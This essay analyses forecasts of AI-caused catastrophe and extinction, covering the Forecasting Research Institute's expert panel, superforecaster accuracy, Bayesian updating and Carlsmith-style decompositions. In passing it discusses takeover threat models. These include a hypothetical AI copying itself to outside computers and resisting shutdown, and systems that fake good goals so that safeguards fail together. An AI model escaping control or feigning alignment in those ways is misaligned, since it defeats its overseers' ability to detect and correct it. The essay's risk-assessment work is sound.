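All of those forecasts predate the events that prompted Coxon's resignation. The institute's more recent forecasts come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Arvind Narayanan advises the panel and calls it extremely valuable, though he argues in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can usefully forecast extinction from AI.

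Wave 9 of the expert panel ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what experts expected in two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The panel also gave forecasts that assumed neither scenario. Bloomberg published these, and the Greek news site Insider.gr relayed them in an article titled *Bloomberg*.

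All the medians in this table are for a global catastrophe caused by AI, and none is for extinction.

| By the end of | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, no scenario assumed | Superforecasters, no scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 2.4% |

According to Insider.gr, both groups roughly doubled their probabilities when they had to assume rapid progress. That would put the median superforecaster's estimate at about 5% by 2100.

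Superforecasters' median for 2100 has hardly changed since the tournament, when it was 2.13%. Their median for 2030 is ten times as high as it was, even though much less time remains, so they seem to expect some of the danger sooner without thinking the total is much greater. The experts' median for 2100 is 5%, compared with 12% in 2022, but the two groups of experts were recruited differently, so this doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

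In the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for global catastrophe. Applying that ratio to the 10% figure would give a 2.5% chance of extinction. This is only a crude guide, because the ratio is between two medians and comes from a different group of people.

Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 5% chance of an event by 2050 that most of humanity could survive. Hubinger gives at least a 10% chance that everyone will die by 2036. But the panel answered before the Hugging Face attack and the release of GPT-6 Astra, and some members may have raised their forecasts since.

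The experts thought AI would account for much of the risk of global catastrophe if it progressed rapidly. Under that assumption, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk from each person's forecasts, and the median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in nearly every other route to catastrophe, so that a pandemic or a war without AI is hard to imagine.

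Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters evidently think AI will probably do serious harm, but they doubt that it will kill more than 800 million people.

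Some forecasters thought a smaller disaster would lead governments to impose protections before a larger one could happen. Both experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

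The panel also forecast harms other than mass death. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight biggest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

### How much weight to give rapid progress

Combining the experts' risk estimates for rapid and slow progress into a single figure requires a probability for each scenario. If rapid progress has probability w and slow progress is the only alternative, the overall risk is w × the rapid-progress estimate + (1 − w) × the slow-progress estimate.

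| Probability of rapid progress | Global catastrophe by 2030 | Global catastrophe by 2050 | Global catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 0.31% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 3% | 6% |
| 75% | 0.77% | 4% | 8% |

If two people accept all the experts' conditional forecasts, one could therefore put the risk by 2100 at 2.8% and the other at 8%, only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The experts' overall medians imply a weight on rapid progress of about 24% for 2030, 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100. These weights should be the same, since the scenarios are about progress up to 2030. They differ partly because the formula leaves out moderate progress, which earlier waves of the panel had included, and partly because a group's medians don't have to add up as one person's probabilities should.

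In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the progress made. *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, though the panel had not given those probabilities.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a forecaster who writes as titotal, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if it hadn't. If she gives rapid progress a probability of p, she should answer 20% + 60% × p. An answer of 23% would mean she gives rapid progress a 5% chance. If she expected those shares to be 70% and 5%, the same answer would mean she gives it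 about a 28% chance. Under the two-scenario formula, a 5% chance of rapid progress implies a 2.4% risk of global catastrophe by 2100, and a 28% chance implies a 4.2% risk.

Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were supposed to work out. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities, though nobody can tell which ones.

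The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel, because in 2030 it can count how many members choose each description, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Its researchers said the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this as fair. The mistake doesn't affect the Wave 9 forecasts for each scenario, since the institute told forecasters which scenario to assume. But it makes the 23% a poor choice for w, even though that figure happens to be close to the weights implied for 2030 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, in which the institute asked panellists when they expected a rapid scenario to arrive.

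Another complaint, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), was that even the slow scenario assumed extremely fast progress, close to general AI by 2030. It included robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. If progress turned out slower than in that scenario, the experts' 2% by 2100 might be too high. The objection is now weaker for research and programming, where AI has improved very quickly in the past year, but it still has some force for robots.

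### Forecasts made by AI, and a more worried group of forecasters

Philip Tetlock, whose work on accountable forecasting led to the idea of superforecasters, is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI systems in place of human forecasters. Harford reports that these systems estimated the chance of AI killing 10% of the world's population at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. These are again forecasts of global catastrophe, and Harford gives none for extinction.

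AIRO also covers losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to check those forecasts within a few years, which may help them judge the forecasts of larger losses. For example, if the systems forecast two AI accidents of that size by 2030 and ten happened, people would have good reason to distrust the systems' low figure for a catastrophe too.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and much of the argument about extinction is conditional. They may also be repeating human forecasts, like the language models that answered AI Impacts' question, so their rough agreement with the panel only weakly supports its estimates.

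Some human forecasters with good records are much more worried. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, based on answers from 13 people. The estimate assumes that no other catastrophe happens before someone builds AI that can plan strategically and act on its plans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out Samotsvety for strong results in his forecasting contests, and that its estimates of AI risk were higher than the average superforecaster's.

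Samotsvety's 25% estimate is for AI takeover, which people might survive, so it isn't directly comparable to the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction. But even if only one in ten takeovers ended in extinction, Samotsvety's estimate would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction, more than six times that median.

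## Whether past accuracy shows whose estimate to trust

Samotsvety's members have good forecasting records, and so do the superforecasters whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Accurate forecasters evidently disagree about AI. Still, the best reason to prefer the superforecasters' low figures is their record, so how much to trust those figures depends on what that record measures.

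### How researchers grade forecasts

Researchers often grade forecasters with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two people forecast rain for ten days, and it rains on three of them. Anna says 30% every day and scores 0.21. Ben says 60% on five days, three of which are wet, and 0% on the other five, and he scores 0.12. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days when Anna said 30% and on 60% of the days when Ben said 60%. Ben scores better because he could tell likely wet days from dry ones, a skill called resolution. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists calibration and resolution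 as the score's two key components.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts, especially when the probabilities are tiny. If a forecaster gives each of a set of events a 0.05% chance, about one in 2,000 should happen. If the true frequency were ten times as high, there would still be an 83% chance that none happened in 38 questions. Her Brier score would hardly be worse either, because when an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% adds only 0.01 to the squared error and a forecast of 0.05% adds practically nothing.

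Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with clear answers and short deadlines, unlike questions about human extinction. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives typical examples, such as whether a country will enter a recession in the next year or whether an incumbent will win an election, and warns that skill at such questions depends on their being so well defined.

A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But even 300 days is a small fraction of the time to 2100. Astral Codex Ten calls one study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in research on long-term forecasting, which is scarce because few scientists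 want to wait decades for a result.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct check, because the same people answered questions about the next few years and about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

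The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
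| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The often-quoted averages of 9.7% and 24.6% are correct, but they rest on only four results. The experts' advantage was mainly that they were less wrong, since even they gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance.

The experts gave the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because the results weren't independent. General improvements in language models probably raised all four. If the results are counted as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by perhaps 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, and only on the pace of AI progress.

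The experts had no such advantage in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. In both fields the experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters, so trusting the group that expected more change would have worked for AI but not for climate technology.

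Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. This is a reason for caution in using the record to judge forecasts of extinction, because a rule that nothing ever changes would put the chance of extinction at zero and would look perfectly accurate as long as humanity survived.

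The participants were skilled forecasters. They were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked in about the bottom 3% of participants. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The comparison used only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, so it could have missed a weak link. But it found no support for the claim that accurate forecasters know extinction is unlikely.

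More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Underestimating AI and underestimating the danger

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since the tournament. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

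The forecasting error was smaller than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. A score of 33% therefore means five problems solved, and 14% means about two. Before the survey, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had already solved three different ones. The models made five years' expected progress in a few weeks, which on this test meant solving three more problems than the experts had forecast for 2026.

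Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions, including his own, with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less. His own predictions had also been too slow. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, so a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This is a good reason to listen to insiders about the speed of progress.

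Some people who expect very fast progress have overshot by more. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Their predictions were still closer than those of a forecaster who expected almost nothing to happen.

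Superforecasters who were wrong about AI's abilities could still be right about extinction. A forecaster can give a low estimate of extinction because they think powerful AI is far away or because they think people would survive its arrival, and benchmark scores mostly test the first belief.

Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100, and thought it would have a 0.5% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived. Her estimates of extinction would be 0.025% by 2036 and 0.4% by 2100. After seeing how fast AI has improved, she raises the chances of arrival to 40% and 95% but keeps the 0.5% unchanged. Her extinction estimates become 0.2% and 0.475%. The estimate for 2036 is eight times as high as before, while the estimate for 2100 has risen by less than a fifth.

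Superforecasters' estimates of the chance of global catastrophe changed in roughly this way between 2022 and 2026. They rose tenfold for 2030 but barely changed for 2100. To agree with Hubinger about the next ten years, the forecaster in the example would also have to raise her estimate from 0.5% to at least 25%. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance even when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive.

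Superforecasters should still raise their estimates of extinction risk somewhat after underestimating AI progress, because faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment. Their mistakes may also reveal a problem with their method. They usually start from how often similar things have happened, then adjust a little for the present case. Astral Codex Ten suggests that in AI this may work worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models. If so, it may also work badly for extinction by AI, which has never happened and has no obvious set of similar events to start from.

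Others think the run of misses is less damning. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on about one in 20 of the predictions she makes with 95% confidence. Advances in AI also tend to come together, so forecasters may have made one large mistake between 2022 and 2026 that shows up in dozens of questions. Each further miss makes that explanation harder to believe, but even a clear flaw in the method would only be a reason to trust the low estimates less, and wouldn't show what the right ones are.

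### What a decade of survival would show

Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose somebody trusts two forecasters equally. One says AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction in each decade, and the other says 0.05%. A decade passes and humanity survives.

The first forecaster had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.95%. By Bayes' rule, trust in each should now be proportional to the starting trust multiplied by the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

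trust in the first forecaster = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9995) ≈ 47%

Trust in the second forecaster rises to about 53%. If the person weights each forecast by her trust in it, her estimate for the next decade falls only from 5.0% to 4.8%, although the forecasters disagree by a factor of 200. Her trust in the first forecaster would fall to 10% only after about 210 years of survival.

Both forecasters expected humanity to survive the decade, so its survival is only weak evidence about whose estimate to trust. A surprising event can be much stronger evidence. The experts had given the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. A reader who had trusted both groups equally would, based on that result alone, now place 79% of their trust in the experts and 21% in the superforecasters, but only on questions about AI progress.

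Humanity's survival to 2036 would therefore be weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, but by then there will be much other evidence, such as whether anyone has built superintelligence and, if so, how it behaved.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament used agreement with other forecasters as a substitute for accuracy, and the participants who scored best gave lower estimates of extinction. The substitute makes some sense because, on ordinary questions, a group's median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' individual forecasts, so someone who can predict it probably knows a good deal about the subject.

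Scoring forecasters on how well they predict their colleagues' answers has a weakness, because the whole group can be wrong together. If the institute had scored the Olympiad question this way, a superforecaster who correctly guessed that her colleagues would say 2.3% would have earned top marks, even though AI reached the gold-medal standard about three years later. Agreement is least useful as a measure of accuracy when forecasters share a mistaken assumption, and their shared mistakes are best documented on AI progress.

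### Looking for informative events before 2030

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that people can check, like the cruxes that the sceptics and worried experts searched for. In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a case study on AI risk that used "conditional trees". Forecasters start with an outcome, such as extinction by 2100, and work back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The tree branches at each event, and forecasters estimate the chance of the final outcome on each branch.

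Suppose, for example, that the two forecasters disagree about whether an AI system will copy itself to outside computers before 2030 and keep running for a month while people try to stop it. The forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 10% per decade gives this a 60% chance, and the other gives it 5%. If a reader starts out trusting them equally, the split should become 92% for the first forecaster and 8% for the second if it happens, and 30% and 70% if it doesn't. Either result would be far more informative than a decade of survival.

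METR (2025) ran a small pilot of a related idea with the institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results in the near future. Such exercises can at least record what people think a test result would mean before they have a reason to explain it away.

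But the approach only works if the two sides make different predictions about the near future. If both forecasters had put the chance of the system escaping at 30%, its escape would not change how much to trust one forecaster relative to the other. The two sides may disagree on few such predictions, since even the best crux that the sceptics and worried experts found would barely have narrowed the gap between them.

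The chance that an escaped AI system would cause human extinction, the last step of the argument, is also still a guess, because nobody can test it. A forecaster could be right that a system will escape and wrong about what happens next. Near-term results can show who understands AI systems better, which matters for the early steps, but they show much less about whether a takeover would kill everyone.

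### AI forecasters

Most forecasters may soon be AI systems. In 2026 AI systems matched, or very nearly matched, the best humans on ordinary questions. The evidence comes mainly from ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger, Bastani and colleagues created to compare AI and human forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also became the first to rank above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

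On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Entrants forecast, among other things, the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Hindustan Times noted that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only four months. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, called such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

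Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI models match superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it raises specific objections: the human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked mostly alone and did little updating, although they usually forecast in teams. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

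AI systems may also be relying on other people's judgement. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026) found that, as of 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than the price they were shown, and that none, including the superforecasters and Cassi's system, had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of entrants. Copying a good market price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but there is no trustworthy market price for extinction.

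Professional forecasters and the best AI systems still seem about equally accurate on short-term questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

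Forecasting extinction requires other skills, including conditional forecasting, which AI systems did badly in the institute's earlier test. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected the systems to keep improving steadily but thought they were still behind the top superforecasters.

Decisions about AI require forecasts of cause and effect, which are harder still. Developers might stop training mostly after something alarming has happened. Catastrophe could then be more likely in futures where they stop than in futures where they continue, even if stopping always reduces the risk. A forecaster who correctly estimated the chance of catastrophe given a pause could therefore leave a government thinking, wrongly, that pauses are dangerous.

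The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times to see its effect. They can't do this with the real world, so success in the game would only suggest that a system can reason about causes.

AI systems, like people, are also weak at forecasting AI itself. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, counts it as a failure that leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Telling a system to assume that AI will progress quickly doesn't seem to fix the problem, because the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would lead to. No AI forecaster has existed long enough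 to have a record on questions that take even five years to resolve.

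## Estimates built from parts, and the case against any number

If nobody's forecasting record can show whose extinction estimate to trust, readers can still ask how people reached their estimates. Hubinger hasn't published the working behind his "more than 10%". A few researchers have split the danger into steps, given each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. Anyone who disagrees with one of them can change it and see how much the final estimate changes.

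Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make plans, with a good understanding of what more power would let them do. He split the argument that such systems will take over by 2070 into six premises. Each probability in the table assumes all the premises above it are true.

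| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | First five 15 points lower | First five 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 65% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 25% | 55% |
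| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 50% | 80% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 25% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
| **Total** | **5.1%** | | **1.0%** | **17.5%** |

Raising each of the first five inputs by 15 percentage points gives a total eighteen times higher than lowering each by 15, yet few readers would find 25% or 55% any stranger than Carlsmith's 40%. His own low and high values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate drifted between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

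In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but left the six inputs in his text unchanged. He could have doubled the total with small changes to the inputs, such as raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe, which people might survive. His last premise is that losing power would ruin humanity's future, and he doesn't factor in how hard it would be to kill every human. If a takeover had a one in four chance of killing everyone, his original inputs would put extinction by 2070 at about 1.4%. But he regards the 5% as a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for cases where AI systems seize power without all six premises being true, and he leaves out the risk from people misusing AI.

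### Multiplying the ways of failing to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could come through. They describe four:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

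AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 10% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The table shows this and other combinations from the paper.

| View | Barriers | Ban | Goals | Detection | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
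| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that figure is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 34% and 99.99% respectively, which differ by a factor of about three. The paper also gives a roughly 24% to 81% chance of destruction for someone who thinks each way of surviving has a 5% to 25% chance of working, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75 to the fourth power).

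None of these numbers can be compared with Hubinger's. They cover a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes a drastic fall in population lasting for millennia and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, as well as extinction. Scientific barriers are a poor hope over that period because they would have to hold for millennia, but a much better one over ten years, when they would only have to delay extremely powerful AI past 2036.

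Cappelen and colleagues think their method makes it hard to put the risk below 5%. To get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives barriers and bans together an 80% chance of working must also give alignment and detection together at least a 75% chance. Cappelen and colleagues regard those as strong opinions. The opinions probably are strong over thousands of years, but a person could reasonably hold both about the next decade.

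### How the structure affects the answer

Both methods use the same arithmetic. Carlsmith restated his premises as chances of avoiding each step (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%) and got the same answer. But people respond to the two versions differently.

A reader who finds every detailed claim about the future far-fetched might give each one a 10% chance. That reader would put the risk at one in a million using Carlsmith's six premises, but at 66% using the four ways of surviving. Cappelen and colleagues chose their structure partly to make sceptics explain how humanity survives, instead of only criticising stories of disaster.

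The number of steps matters too. Suppose a disaster requires ten things to happen, each with a true probability of 99%, but a cautious forecaster gives each only 90%. The true risk is about 90%, and she will report 35%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the same caution can also make an estimate too high. Suppose any one of ten independent events would cause the disaster, and each has a true probability of 1%. If the forecaster is reluctant to go below 10% and gives each event that probability, she will report 65% when the true risk is about 10%.

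Carlsmith tried to guard against this by reducing his argument to three premises, which also came to about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer steps can also mislead, since a single broad premise can hide several conditions that all have to hold.

Most mistakes with these methods probably come from treating the steps as independent. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one accounts for everything we would learn from the earlier steps having happened.

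Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. In a fragile world, each of the four ways of surviving has a 90% chance of failing, and in a robust one it has a 10% chance. The average for each is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives about a 6% chance that all four fail. But if the first one fails, the world is probably fragile, so the second now has an 82% chance of failing. Each further failure raises the chance for the next, to 89% for the third and 90% for the fourth. The correct answer is 50% × 82% × 89% × 90%, or about 33%, more than five times the first estimate.

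AI developers' safeguards could easily fail together like this, because a system clever enough to fake good goals would also be harder to detect. Safeguards can also undermine each other. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' scenarios, a safety measure in 2030 stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity.

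In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates objects to summarising so much uncertainty in one number. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but thinks this average is misleading because the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. In his model, the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

An average can mislead. Suppose that each of the four ways of surviving has an even chance of being 90% or 10% likely to fail, independently of the others. The risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations and 66% in one, and the average is 6%. The world is then probably quite safe, but the average is still the better guide to action because nobody knows which combination is the real one. The low risk in most combinations also depends on independence, which is missing in the example of the fragile and robust worlds, where the risk is 66% in half of the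 cases.

### Whether superintelligence could arrive in time

Hubinger says he fears superintelligence. His probability that it causes human extinction by 2036 can't exceed his probability that it exists by then. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the chance that superintelligence, if it arrived by 2036, would kill everyone by that date. The table does this for Hubinger's minimum of 10% and for Alex Turner's one in three, assuming that all the danger comes from superintelligence.

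| Chance of superintelligence by 2036 | Needed to reach 10% | Needed to reach one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Impossible |
| 20% | 50% | Impossible |
| 40% | 25% | 83% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 42% |

The real requirements are a little higher, because a system built in late 2035 would have very little time. They would be lower if weaker AI could also cause extinction. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that millions of human-level systems might be dangerous enough if people put them in charge of weapons and much of the economy.

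No large forecasting project seems to have published a current probability for superintelligence by 2036, so an estimate has to rely on the available forecasts of lesser milestones.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI, which it required to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It reported a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. That implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 for the experts, and less by 2036.

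**The AI Futures Project**, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an AI company will have an "automated coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly again later that year.

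In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. The median for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, was August 2028.

These median dates range from 2028 to 2050, partly because the definitions differ. A system could assemble the model car and pass the exams without being better than most lawyers, accountants and managers at their jobs. None of these milestones is superintelligence, which would presumably come later.

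A person who accepts the Metaculus date, and expects superintelligence within two or three years of it, might put the chance of superintelligence by 2036 at about 50%. Hubinger's 10% would then require only a one in five chance that it kills everyone by then. But a person who accepts the expert panel's date might give AGI a 15% chance by 2036 and superintelligence less than 10%, so the risk would be below 10% even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone as soon as it arrived.

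The check therefore doesn't refute Hubinger's estimate, but it shows that the estimate depends on timelines much shorter than the panel's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the panel has underestimated AI progress before, and its medians don't show how uncertain the experts were. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest came from disagreement between experts.

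Marcus Williams's estimate of a 70% chance of extinction by September 2029, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, is harder to defend. It requires at least a 70% chance that superintelligence arrives by then under those conditions. Kokotajlo expects faster progress than most forecasters do, but he gave only an even chance that AI would be able to replace an AI company's programmers by mid-2028, about a year before Williams's deadline. Kokotajlo's forecast also covers futures in which governments intervene, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, Williams has to be nearly certain that AI would go extremely quickly from replacing programmers to killing everyone.

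### The objection to using any of these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates, whatever the method. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. When they reposted it in 2026, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

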